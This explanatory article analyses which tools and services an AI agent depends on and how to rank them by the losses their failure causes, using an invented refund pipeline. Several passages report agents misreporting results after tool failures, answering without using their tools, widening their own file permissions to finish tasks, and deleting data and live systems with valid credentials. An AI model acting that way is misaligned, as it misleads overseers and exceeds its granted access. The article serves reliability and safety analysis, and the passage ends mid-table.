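# Identifying critical tool and service dependencies of AI agents by the consequences of their failure

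## What an AI agent depends on and what it means for a dependency to fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model. Agents answer customers' emails, query databases, write software and move money. The model usually runs on another company's servers, other teams maintain the databases, and a login system grants the agent access. Each of these is a dependency, meaning something outside the agent's own code whose failure can change what the agent does or achieves.

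The criticality of a dependency is how much its users lose if it fails, taking into account how often it fails and how soon someone notices. Reliability engineers estimated this for machinery and ordinary software long before agents existed. Much of their vocabulary also applies to agents, but they usually assumed that a program with a missing input would either stop or do something its programmer had specified in advance, and that assumption does not hold for agents.

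### From model call to tool call to result

A language model can use a database only by outputting a request for the surrounding program to run a function. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides this process into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The application runs the matching code. It then sends the result to the model in a second request, together with the earlier exchange. The model produces a final answer or another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats. One of the guide's example tools issues refunds for lost orders, so the code that the application runs may well pay out money.

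By default, the model in this loop determines which tools to call and how many times. The result typically comes back as a string, which the model interprets, so a correct record, an error code and a wrong record all reach the model through the same channel.

Many tools now come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled" and allows a server's list of tools to change over time.

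### An invented refund pipeline

A hypothetical online shop handles refund requests with three agents. An intake agent reads customers' emails and extracts the order number and the complaint. A decision agent looks up the order in a database, queries a shipment-tracking MCP server for the parcel's location, reads the shop's policy documents, and approves or refuses the refund. A payment agent issues approved refunds through a payment service and records each one in a ledger. The agents form a pipeline, in which each agent's output is the next one's input. All three use the same model provider and the same identity service, which issues and checks their credentials. The shop receives 1,000 requests a day averaging $40 each, for a daily total of about $40,000.

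### What the three agents depend on

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads an agent's source code and maps its connections. The paper sorts what the program finds into agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and packaged skills), memory, and control policies such as approval steps. These categories suit source code, but an analysis of failure also has to include what must already be in place for the code to work, above all credentials and the cloud.

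The three agents depend first on the model provider, without which none of them can take a step. Next come the tools and MCP servers for order lookup, shipment tracking and payment, followed by the data stores, which for the shop are the order database, the policy documents, the ledger and any notes the agents keep between steps. Keeping this kind of memory has become a little more fragile under the current version of MCP. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced in July that it had retired sessions, so each request is now independent. A server that needs to keep state between calls, such as an open shopping basket, can give the model an identifier, which the model must repeat in every later call. If the model repeats the identifier incorrectly, or it expires, the next call fails even though the server is healthy.

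Credentials and permissions are easy to leave off a list of dependencies. The MCP specification lets a server show only the tools that the caller's credential permits. If the payment agent's credential loses a permission overnight, the refund tool may be missing from the agent's tool list in the morning, with no failed call in the logs.

Agents also depend on other agents and on people. The payment agent, for example, depends on the decision agent's verdict. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and a shop might well want an employee to confirm refunds above some amount. That employee is then a dependency too, and can fail by being asleep when a request arrives or by approving every request.

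All of this runs on cloud services. IBM's *What is dependency mapping?* calls links between different types of component "vertical" and links between similar components "horizontal". The pipeline's diagram shows the horizontal links but often leaves out the vertical ones, so the order database and the tracking server may look unrelated even if they run in the same data centre.

An agent can depend on any of these to a greater or lesser degree. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which supplies much of the field's standard vocabulary, describes a scale from total dependence, where any failure of system B makes system A fail, to complete independence. It defines trust as accepted dependence and adds that trust can be measured. The less provision A has for surviving B's failures, the more it trusts B, whether or not anybody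 decided that it should. By that measure, the decision agent trusts the tracking server completely if it has no other source for a parcel's location.

### Faults and failures

In the same vocabulary, a service failure occurs when the service a user receives departs from correct service. A fault is the actual or supposed cause. An error is the intermediate step, a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach a user.

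An example shows why it is useful to distinguish faults, errors and failures. An access key expires at the parcel carrier, and the tracking server stops receiving updates. This fault leads to an error when the server's stored records go out of date. The service fails when the decision agent asks about a parcel that arrived on Tuesday and the server answers "in transit". The agent observes only this failure, which is an external fault from its point of view. The false answer enters the agent's working notes, and the agent may then fail too by approving a refund for goods the customer has. The chain continues when the payment agent receives the approval. If the order is too old for a refund under the shop's policy, the decision agent refuses anyway and the false status does no harm.

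Avižienis and colleagues judge whether a service has failed by what it is meant to do, and a written specification can describe that incorrectly. So a tracking server that promptly returns the wrong status in the agreed format has failed, regardless of its uptime.

### Late, wrong, and unannounced

Failures are either timing failures, where the result comes late or never, or content failures, where the result arrives but is wrong or unusable. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) splits these two classes into six failure modes, based on problem reports from 1,774 public MCP code repositories. The table applies these modes to the tracking server and a parcel that has arrived.

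| Failure mode | Class | What the decision agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | Timing | "Delivered", two minutes late |
| Silent drop | Timing | Nothing; the call hangs |
| Explicit error | Content | An error message in place of a status |
| Invalid output | Content | A number where the status should be |
| Incorrect output | Content | "Lost in transit" |
| Minor mistake | Content | "Delivered", with one digit of the date wrong |

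Iannillo and colleagues left out truncated and partial results when they turned these modes into artificial faults for their experiments, but any working list of failure modes should include them. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) cut a data file short so that an agent received only half of the rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

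A second division, independent of the first, is between signalled and unsignalled failures. A signalled failure comes with a warning, such as an error code, while an unsignalled one returns a normal-looking result. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, give the example of a bank-balance tool that returns the status "ok" and a few garbage characters instead of the balance. In their tests Gemini 2.5 Flash, by now an old model, reported signalled failures honestly every time under a typical operator's prompt but often misreported unsignalled ones. Engineers who work on agents tend to call an unsignalled failure a silent failure. The older literature uses that term differently. For Avižienis and colleagues, it means that a service delivers nothing at all, which a simple timeout will catch.

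Even a signalled failure may not reach the model. MCP reports errors in two ways. When a tool fails, for example because a service it relies on is down, the error is included in the tool's result, and the specification recommends that the agent's software pass it on to the model. When the request is invalid or the server fails, the error is sent separately, and passing it on is optional. Two agents with the same model and tools can therefore give their models different information about the same failure.

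Finally, failures differ in how long they last. Iannillo and colleagues call a failure permanent if it recurs on every call until somebody repairs the cause, transient if it soon clears up without help, and intermittent if it comes and goes in bursts. Retrying makes sense after a transient failure, but it is useless if the failure is permanent. Intermittent failures are harder to handle because a single good response looks like a recovery. Retrying a refund request that timed out is also risky, because the payment service may already have moved the money and a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

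The agents in that study did not make these distinctions. In the reasoning traces that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model typically guessed that it had formatted its request badly and tried a variation, or switched to a related tool, even when the fault was permanent. In one run, the agent retried the same failing tool twelve times in a row. The study used two open-weight OpenAI models, neither near the frontier of late 2026. Stronger models may diagnose faults better, but it would be unwise to assume so without testing them.

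### What sets agents apart from ordinary software

An engineer can read a conventional program and list the services it will call, in what order and under what conditions, but an agent's code shows only which calls are possible. Wang and colleagues describe a research agent that has a search tool and can hand work to a second agent, which can send email. The code doesn't determine whether the search, handover or email will happen on a given run, so their program maps every path the code permits. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that such variation complicates compliance audits and alters failure modes. In the refund shop, the decision agent might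 consult the tracking server for one email and skip it for an identical one.

Agents also differ from conventional programs in that they can improvise a fallback. When a conventional program cannot get a value, it raises an exception, then stops or follows a fallback that a programmer chose. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, the tools for finding academic conferences refused access, and the agent answered from what the model had learned in training. The automated judge gave the answer 9.4 out of 10 for task completion. The training data covers well-known conferences, but an agent that answered from memory about a particular customer's parcel would be making the answer up.

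Agents sometimes skip their tools even when the tools work. The study found plausible answers given without evidence from tools in 27 of 450 runs with injected faults and in 21 of 450 runs without injected faults. An audit that examines only what happens after failures will miss those 21 runs.

Improvisation can also rescue a task. Kaynar and colleagues locked some files that their agents needed. When they allowed the agents to change the file permissions themselves, the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed correctly rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. An owner might not welcome this, since a payment agent with the same habit might widen its own access rights to get a refund through.

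Operators seldom say which improvisations they will accept from an agent when a tool fails. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts in nine widely available agent frameworks and found no instructions for handling a tool failure in any of them.

### Why call counts mislead

Traffic is a poor basis for ranking dependencies, even though call counts are already in the logs. Suppose each request at the refund shop takes ten model calls, or 10,000 a day, and the decision agent consults the tracking server only when a customer says that a parcel never came, about 200 times a day. Ranking by traffic would make the model provider fifty times as important as the tracking server.

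If the model provider is down for an hour, about 42 requests wait until the agents can work through them, and some customers get their money an hour late. Suppose instead that the tracking server reports delivered parcels as lost for a day. If the true record would have led to a refusal in 50 of the 200 cases, the shop pays out 50 × $40 = $2,000 that it did not owe. The error triggers no alert, so the shop probably pays the same amount again the next day.

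The model provider is still important. A week-long outage would have very different consequences, and so would a new model version that was slightly too generous with refunds. It only makes sense to compare particular failure modes of particular dependencies, and a call count contains no information about those.

Limited experimental evidence supports asking whether a bad response can reach a task at all before asking how many do. Runs in which Iannillo and colleagues' agents met at least one fault scored 2.72 out of 10 for task completion, against 8.15 for the matching runs without faults. Among the affected runs that finished, the number of faulty calls made no detectable difference to the score. But most runs had one permanent fault that was present from the first call, so the damage was largely done by then, and agents that made more calls met more faults. The result therefore doesn't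 show that repeated failures are harmless.

A reviewer can often recognize a poor start from the list of dependencies alone. A poor list gives "unavailable" as the only way each service can fail and counts any call that returns no error code as successful. It omits the identity service and the human approver, and it orders entries by traffic. Nobody can say what the agent does when a given tool returns a well-formed but false answer.

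## Deciding which losses count and how severe they are

The analysis has to start from outcomes, meaning what the refund shop is supposed to achieve and for whom, and work back to the services involved. The code already contains a list of tools, but the severity of a tool's failure depends on who uses it. The shop's order database serves the decision agent and very likely the warehouse too, and an hour without it causes each a different loss. A list of tools also omits losses that occur when no tool fails. For example, every service may answer correctly and the decision agent may still refuse a valid claim, so that a customer doesn't get the $40 they are owed.

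Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues (2018) made a similar complaint in *Criticality Analysis Process Model*. Most earlier standards ranked either projects by the organization's goals or components by their function within a system, so analysts could overlook how much a component mattered to those goals.

### How long each function can stop

Organizations usually work back from outcomes with a business impact analysis. NIST, the US standards agency, describes three steps in its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010). First, the organization identifies the processes that a system supports and decides how long each can stop. It then lists what each process needs to resume, including staff, equipment, software and data. Finally, it sets the order in which to restore those resources.

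Suppose the shop's managers decide that customers can wait a day for a refund. In NIST's terms, the refund process then has a maximum tolerable downtime of 24 hours. Each resource the process depends on gets a recovery time objective, the longest it can be unavailable before the effect on the process becomes unacceptable. The recovery time objective is normally shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because work remains after the resource comes back. For example, staff might need four hours after an outage to compare the ledger with the payment service's records, so that the payment agent doesn't repeat refunds. The model provider, the order database and the payment service would then have 20 hours to recover.

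A separate figure, the recovery point objective, sets how old a backup the organization can accept when it restores data. If the shop restored its ledger from last night's backup, it would have no record of today's refunds, and the payment agent might issue them again. The shop can manage without the ledger for 20 hours, but it can hardly tolerate losing an hour of entries.

In NIST's example, which uses made-up figures, invoicing can stop for 72 hours even though that would affect more than 1,000 staff, but a report can be no more than 30 hours late because the press would notice. Somebody therefore has to ask how long a delay is acceptable for each process. NIST also asks planners to weigh the cost of an interruption against the cost of a faster recovery. For refunds alone, the shop would gain little from paying to keep a second model provider on constant standby.

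These figures describe interruptions much better than mistakes. NIST asks analysts to consider the integrity and confidentiality of data, but it bases the analysis on availability, and the harm from a wrong payment can't be measured in hours. Paulsen and colleagues go further by asking what happens when an activity is in any of five operating states: not operating, impaired, normal, faster or more productive than normal, or producing outputs and actions that nobody intended. A payment agent that pays out faster than staff can check would be in the fourth state. None of the five states covers results that look normal but are wrong, such as a false "in transit" from a tracking server, so a team working with agents should add a state for them.

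The same report recommends going through the system twice. The first pass runs down from goals to workflows, systems and components. The second runs back up from each component to everything its failure would affect, and finds connections the first pass missed. In the refund shop, the identity service might well appear only in the second pass, since it isn't mentioned in any step of a refund. When suppliers disclose little about a component, Paulsen and colleagues suggest testing it, obtaining assurances by contract, or assuming that it is critical.

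### Absence, wrong action and disclosure

Loss through absence occurs when work stops. It grows with time and mostly ends when the service returns. Loss through wrong action occurs when an agent pays money it shouldn't, deletes data or refuses a valid claim. It grows with each action, and the agent can keep acting at full speed while every service appears healthy. Loss through disclosure occurs when an agent reveals something to the wrong person, and repairing the agent afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure.

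Security specialists will recognize availability, integrity and confidentiality here, but wrong action is broader than a loss of data integrity. An agent can read accurate records and still pay the wrong person, even with full authorization. In TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk*, an executive at a company that sells resilience software describes agents that used valid credentials to delete data and live systems, so monitoring detected nothing unusual until the damage was done. The executive suggests asking which processes can tolerate answers that are "probably right". The shop could accept such answers when sorting complaints by topic, but hardly when sending money.

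The shop must also decide whose losses count. A wrongly refused refund shows up in its accounts as $40 saved. Unless the analysis includes customers' losses, an agent that refuses too many claims will look like a success.

### Four levels of severity

Many severity scales are based on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. The current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Its four severity levels are catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. The 2012 version defined them by injury, environmental damage and financial loss, with a death or a loss of $10 million classed as catastrophic.

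*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the severity levels for agents that process documents and ties each level to a response. Its wording suits an agent that produces reports better than one that moves money, so the last column below adds thresholds for the refund shop. These thresholds are invented, but they keep the military standard's tenfold steps. Under the standard's own thresholds, losing two days' worth of refunds could still count as negligible.

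| Level | Military standard, money only | Boston and colleagues | Refund shop, per day of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $10 million or more | The whole process is compromised; halt it | $40,000 or more, or many customers' data exposed |
| Critical | $1 million or more | Materially wrong results; a person reviews them before anyone relies on them | $4,000 or more, a legal duty to customers broken, or one customer's data exposed |
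| Marginal | $100,000 or more | Degraded but usable results; check samples | $400 or more |
| Negligible | Under $100,000 | Minimal effect; handle automatically or defer | Under $400 |

Boston and colleagues tested their severity levels on 220 runs of an early-stage auditing system, using synthetic documents. Fixed rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people, which would save a lot of reviewing. However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones. A severity scale can only sort failures that someone has detected or anticipated.

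### Reversibility and time to detection

The false "lost" reports in the refund shop cost $2,000 a day, which is marginal on the shop's scale. If nobody notices for two days, the same fault will have cost $4,000, the threshold for critical. After 20 days it will have cost $40,000, the threshold for catastrophic.

If the severity level included the delay, this failure would be rated catastrophic from the start, and a reader could not tell a large sudden loss from a small one that ran for weeks. The two need different remedies. A daily comparison with the carrier's records would end the slow loss early but do little about a sudden one. Boston and colleagues' risk assessment combines severity, probability and exposure, while the traditional method, failure mode and effects analysis, uses severity, occurrence and detection. Agents often fail silently, so dropping the separate entry for detection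 seems a mistake.

Reversibility needs its own entry for a similar reason. If the shop holds each payment for an hour before releasing it, double payments happen just as often, but staff can cancel those they catch within the hour. After that, the shop has to rely on the customer to return the money. The entry should therefore state whether the action is reversible and for how long.

The table below applies this to the refund pipeline. It assumes that the shop has no holding period and checks its ledger every night.

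| Outcome | Kind of loss | Loss per day | Can the shop undo it? | When would it notice? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refunds go out | Absence | Customers wait | Yes, by paying late | Within minutes | Negligible; critical after 24 hours |
| A fifth of refunds go out twice | Wrong action | Up to $8,000, borne by the shop | Only if customers return the money | Within a day | Critical |
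| 50 delivered parcels refunded as lost | Wrong action | $2,000, borne by the shop | Only if customers return the money | Perhaps at the end of the month | Marginal |
| 50 valid claims refused | Wrong action | $2,000, borne by customers | Yes, if it can find them | Perhaps never | Critical |
| One customer's address sent to another | Disclosure | One person's privacy | No | If the recipient complains | Critical |

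Two rows have the same dollar loss but different severity levels. The shop legally owes the refused refunds, so its rule about legal duties raises that row to critical. A table based only on the shop's own money would have omitted that row.

### Money, levels or both

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, distinguish quantitative estimates, qualitative categories and semi-quantitative methods, which attach numbers to categories. Their example of a semi-quantitative method is the UK's National Risk Register, which plots impact categories against likelihood categories to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

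Measuring losses in money lets the shop add them up and compare them with the price of a remedy. A check that costs $50 a day and would prevent the $2,000 loss pays for itself if the fault would otherwise occur on more than one day in 40. But nobody knows the price of a misdirected home address, and people soon mistake a guess in a spreadsheet for a measurement. Touzet and colleagues concentrate on quantitative methods, but they say qualitative ones are used partly because the measurement of AI is still poorly developed.

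Severity levels are quicker to assign than dollar amounts, and they let lawyers and customer-service staff contribute without making up a figure. But they discard information. Losses of $4,000 and $39,000 get the same label, and there is no way to add up twenty marginal losses.

A mixture like the shop's, with money bands and a few rules for harms that have no price, is probably best for most pipelines. The table should keep the dollar estimate beside the level so that a later reader can regrade it. Teams that number their levels from 1 to 4 should not do arithmetic with those numbers, though scoring formulas often do, because each one-point step on the shop's scale means roughly ten times the loss.

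### What European law requires of financial firms

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms to carry out a version of this exercise. It doesn't cover an online shop, but it probably covers the company that handles the shop's payments. Covered firms must document the business functions that rely on information technology, map the systems and outside providers that support them, and review the classification at least once a year. Their business impact analysis must use both quantitative and qualitative criteria.

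DORA has a single threshold instead of four levels, and firms apply it to functions. A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance with its authorization or with financial services law. So a function that keeps running but gives wrong results can meet the test. However, "defective" appears only in the part about compliance. Lawyers could argue over whether wrong results count as a "disruption" under the rest, so a cautious firm would assume that they do.

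There is no official list of such functions, as the European Commission confirmed in *DORA001*, an answer published by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA. Each firm decides case by case, and may consider whether key services or legal duties depend on the function, how a disruption would affect the wider economy, and how readily other providers could take over. The Commission's answer gives a shortened definition that omits financial performance and the word "defective", so firms should work from the regulation itself. EIOPA's *DORA019* explains that a function can be an activity, service, process or operation, and that support functions count too, so a bank could not exclude an agent from the analysis merely because it works in the back office.

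BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, followed with non-binding guidance on AI on 18 December 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI*. A law firm's summary, Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), reports that firms are to treat AI systems under the same rules as their other systems and test them in proportion to their criticality. This testing is harder with language models because outside providers update them so often. BaFin also distinguishes the integrity of data, on which DORA concentrates, from its quality. For example, the out-of-date parcel record on the shop's tracking server is wrong even though nobody has tampered with it.

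### Signs of bad work

A severity table that marks every function as critical does not help anyone decide what to fix first. This often happens because no one had to state how long each function could be unavailable. A reviewer can ask for that time limit and the name of the person who agreed to it.

A severity rating is also suspect if the tool's owner set it alone. The owner of the payment tool knows how it breaks, but may not know what happens to a customer whose claim the shop wrongly refuses. Paulsen and colleagues recommend that the analyst consult business leaders, lawyers, privacy specialists and suppliers as well as engineers.

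Some tables cover only downtime. For the refund shop, such a table would include the first row above but omit the double payments, the undeserved refunds, the refused claims and the misdirected address.

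## Listing dependencies from code and configuration

The refund shop's severity table describes losses, such as refunds for parcels that have already arrived. To connect each loss to its possible causes, the shop needs a list of what each agent depends on. Source code and configuration files are the easiest place to start, because the shop can read them without running the agents.

### What a package list leaves out

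Many companies already keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its foreign partners updated the baseline for these lists in July. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), an entry gives a component's name, version, producer, identifiers and licence, its links to other components, and a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the component's file. When somebody discovers a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to check whether it uses that library.

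For the shop's three agents, the list might contain an agent framework, an MCP client, a database driver and the payment service's code library. It would be the same whether only the payment agent or all three agents could issue refunds, and whether or not an employee had to confirm large ones. The links in an SBOM record which components include others, so they don't show that the decision agent calls the tracking server over a network.

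CISA's baseline covers AI software, but it treats extra fields for AI as out of scope and refers readers to guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. That guidance's "system data flow" element can cover the external services a system uses and the protocols its agents use to communicate. This is closer to what the shop needs, but the guidance is voluntary, and a link to a document is enough to fill in the element. The group considered a separate element for a system's autonomy but decided against it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, liked much of the guidance but said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* that many of its categories are hard to measure, or even to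 define consistently across organizations.

### From source code to a graph

AgentFlow, Wang and colleagues' program for mapping an agent's connections, recovers many of the missing links from source code. Their paper demonstrates it on the example program mentioned earlier, in which a research agent can search the web and hand work to an operations agent that can send email. The operations agent gets its email tool from an MCP server, with a setting that requires approval for every call. The two agents share a stored session, so each can read what the other has recorded there.

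This program's code only adds the email tool to the operations agent's tool list. The agent framework makes the call later, if the model generates a request for it. A conventional analysis follows calls from one function to another, so it would miss this connection. AgentFlow instead uses a catalogue of 143 constructs from five popular frameworks, with the meaning of each. It first finds these constructs in the code and traces every name back to its definition, so it can match the item in the agent's tool list to the email server defined a few lines earlier. It then works out the links within each agent and finally the links between agents.

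AgentFlow represents each agent, tool, policy or other item it finds as a node labelled with its type. Three graphs connect the same nodes in different ways.

The component graph records what each agent consists of, using links that have no direction. In the example, it links the research agent to its model, instructions, search function and session. It links the operations agent to its own model and instructions and to the email tool, which is also linked to the approval policy.

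The control-flow graph records where execution can go next. Wang and colleagues write each step as a triple (*a*, *g*, *t*), which means that agent *a* can pass control to target *t* subject to policy *g*. The target is a tool or another agent, and the policy may be absent. The example contains three such steps:

- (research agent, no policy, web search)
- (research agent, no policy, operations agent)
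- (operations agent, approval, email tool)

The only route to the email tool goes through the approval policy, which is the kind of fact a package list can't express.

The data-flow graph shows where information can go. Prompts feed into agents, agents pass arguments to tools and get results back, and agents exchange messages or read and write shared memory. A false search result could therefore enter the research agent, reach the operations agent through the handover or the shared session, and end up in an email. The session route is easy to overlook because neither agent sends the other anything. The graph also helps trace how far a failure spreads.

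AgentFlow can generate an agent bill of materials from the component graph. This is a machine-readable list of an agent's models, prompts, tools, memory and permissions, and the links between them. The query that builds it starts from each agent and collects the prompts, models, capabilities, memory and other agents connected to it. The query doesn't collect control policies, so it is worth keeping the control-flow graph as well to see which tools require approval.

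### How much AgentFlow finds

Wang and colleagues gathered 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. To compare AgentFlow with two earlier tools, they sampled 60 projects, 20 from each of the three frameworks that all the tools support.

| Tool | Projects analysed, out of 60 | Median nodes per project | Median links per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 | 17 | 28 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 2.5 | 2 |

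Another test compared bills of materials for 100 projects. AgentFlow analysed 98 of the projects and recovered 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. Of these links, 403 connect an agent to a tool, MCP server or packaged skill, and 50 connect two agents. A scanner from the company Trusera listed more components, 3,615, but they were mostly models and software packages, and it recorded no links. Cisco's scanner found 141 components and 22 links, nearly all between an agent and its model.

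These figures are counts, and a tool could also get a high count by listing dependencies that don't exist. The paper doesn't give an error rate for the graphs, but its security test offers some evidence that they are accurate. AgentFlow searched the projects for paths by which text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, and two of the researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand. They judged 73 to be real risks. In another 25, the path existed but led to something less dangerous than reported, such as a database query that could only read. The path was therefore real in 98 of the 100 cases. Those 25 paths also matter for an analysis of failures, since a read-only tool such as the shop's tracking server can still return a wrong answer.

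AgentFlow maps every path the code permits, so its graphs may include links that no agent ever uses. This is the better way to err when looking for dependencies, because a missing link can hide a loss, while an unused one wastes some of a reviewer's time. Across the whole collection, the median graph had 208 nodes and 206 links, and the largest had 17,678 links. (The sample's medians are much smaller, presumably because the researchers reduced each tool's output to a few common categories before comparing them.) Reviewing thousands of links one by one is impractical, so it makes sense to begin with the tools that could cause a loss in the severity table.

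AgentFlow also misses some risks. When the researchers inspected 100 unflagged agents that had powerful tools, they found nine risks it should have reported. The main causes were tools that the program attaches while running and custom wrappers. The shop could easily run into the first problem. If its code fetches a list of tools from the tracking server at start-up and gives them all to the decision agent, the source code contains no tool names. If the server's address is in a configuration file, the source code doesn't contain that either.

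Configuration files fill some of these gaps. They often hold server addresses, model names, credential names and the amount above which an employee must confirm a refund. An inventory should combine the code graph with the settings of the live system, not those on a developer's laptop.

Neither source shows much about what a tool itself depends on. AgentFlow doesn't analyse the inside of tools or libraries, so its graph would end at the tracking server and omit the parcel carrier that supplies the data. The shop has to ask the server's owner what the server depends on, and some dependencies will become apparent only in operation. AgentFlow is also limited to Python and its five frameworks, and it doesn't handle finished products such as Claude Code or agents built in low-code editors. Its median analysis took 14 seconds, so a team could run it on every release.

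### Recording what each agent may do

The graph for the refund shop would show that the payment agent can reach the refund tool, but not how broad the agent's credential is or who is responsible for the agent. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a format for this kind of information. The format refers to existing SBOMs for packages and model details, and adds fields for what an agent is authorized to do.

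Four of these fields matter most here. The autonomy level describes how far the agent can act without a person. The tool tier grades how risky a tool is, and the inventory notes the highest tier the agent can use. Credential scope covers what the agent's login allows, and approval gates are the points where a person must agree. The format also has fields for the owner, business criticality, memory, logs and an emergency stop. It stores hashes of prompts so a reader can detect a change without seeing the text. Whoever fills in the inventory can mark a field as unknown or not applicable.

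A program then calculates a risk score out of 100 from six inputs: autonomy, the highest tool tier, the sensitivity of the data, exposure to external systems, how long memory lasts, and weak governance, such as missing logs or approvals. The rules are fixed, so a reviewer can see why an agent received its score. Thirteen open-source agents averaged 53.5. AutoGPT, an early general-purpose agent, scored highest at 71 because of its autonomy, powerful tools and access to internal data.

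Dutta and Moharir also scored the agents with a second formula that used different weights. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "Moderate" or "Elevated", only 46% of the time. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide what to review first and to notice changes, and say it isn't a certificate of safety.

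The score would mislead the refund shop even as a guide to what to review first, because it measures authority rather than the consequences of failure. The tracking server can't change anything, so it would probably add very little to the decision agent's score. But false "lost" reports from that server cost the shop $2,000 a day.

The format is more useful for revealing changes. Dutta and Moharir altered the inventories of their 13 agents in up to three random ways each, for example by adding a tool, widening a permission, removing an approval gate or turning off logging. Their program found all 33 changes and classified each correctly. The test was narrow because every change was in a field that the program compares. In practice, an administrator might widen the payment agent's credential in the identity service and forget to update the inventory. The program would miss this change because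 it relies on what the inventory declares and has no command that reads an agent's source code or live settings.

The paper's coverage figures deserve more scepticism. AgentRiskBOM covers 14 of 16 capabilities, compared with 1 for an ordinary SBOM and 1.5 to 2 for formats that describe AI models. But Dutta and Moharir drew up the list of 16 themselves, and one item on it is a "forensic readiness score", which their program calculates. They also chose the 14 risk categories behind the finding that their format exposes 100% of the relevant risks and an ordinary SBOM 10.5%. The comparison establishes that older formats lack these fields, but not that these are the right fields. The 16 don't include fallbacks, which matter a great deal when a tool fails.

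AgentFlow and AgentRiskBOM would work well together because the shop could compare AgentFlow's code graph with AgentRiskBOM's declared inventory. If the inventory lists only the payment agent as able to issue refunds, but the graph links the decision agent to the refund tool, the mismatch reveals a mistake that the shop can catch before it affects customers.

### Other formats and the official standards

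*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an extended SBOM that adds model weights, system prompts, initial memory and MCP servers. Customers can't hash a commercial model's weights without access to them, so the paper proposes that the provider certify which model is served at a given versioned address. Otherwise, the shop has to trust that the provider hasn't changed the model.

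The inventory in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records each packaged skill's declared permissions and exact dependencies. For MCP servers, the format in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) records each tool's description, the inputs it accepts, which inputs are risky, and whether the server keeps an audit log. Hao and Tan used these fields to detect four of six common developer mistakes, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.727. The other two mistakes involve data moving from one tool to another or from an image into a tool call, and detecting them required records of the agent in operation.

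*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) uses a confusingly similar name, "agentic AIBOMs", for bills of materials that software agents maintain and that mostly list ordinary software.

The two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, are still adapting to agents. CycloneDX has been able to list services, their providers and their links to other components since version 1.2 in May 2020, so the tracking server would fit into an existing file. Version 2.0 adds declared behaviour, which covers the tools an agent may call and the points where a person must approve, and observed behaviour, which covers what the system has done. CycloneDX scheduled this version for the fall of 2026 and expected the standards body Ecma International to ratify it in December. Until that happens, the ratified text is the second edition of Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials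 specification* (2025).

SPDX is further behind on agents. In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1, which extends the format to services and operations but is meant only for testing. The next month, *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) listed security use cases for agents among the plans for a second candidate. One of the tools announced in October in SPDX's *News & Announcements* still produces version 3.0.1 files.

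OWASP, the software security foundation behind CycloneDX, is also drafting an agent bill of materials. *AgBOM with CycloneDX* is labelled "work in progress", but its sample file is a helpful model. The file describes a finance agent that depends on a web-search tool. It gives the tool's address, login method, read-only scope and three-second timeout, but doesn't name the tool's owner, describe the data it returns, or specify what the agent should do if the search fails.

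Until these standards are ready, a team can put the extra fields into a CycloneDX file as custom properties, as OWASP's sample does, and convert them later.

### An entry for the tracking server

The table shows what the shop might record about its shipment-tracking server. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Where the shop finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 3.2, with a hash of the tool descriptions taken on 1 December | Server |
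| Owner | The head of deliveries, with a named deputy | Management |
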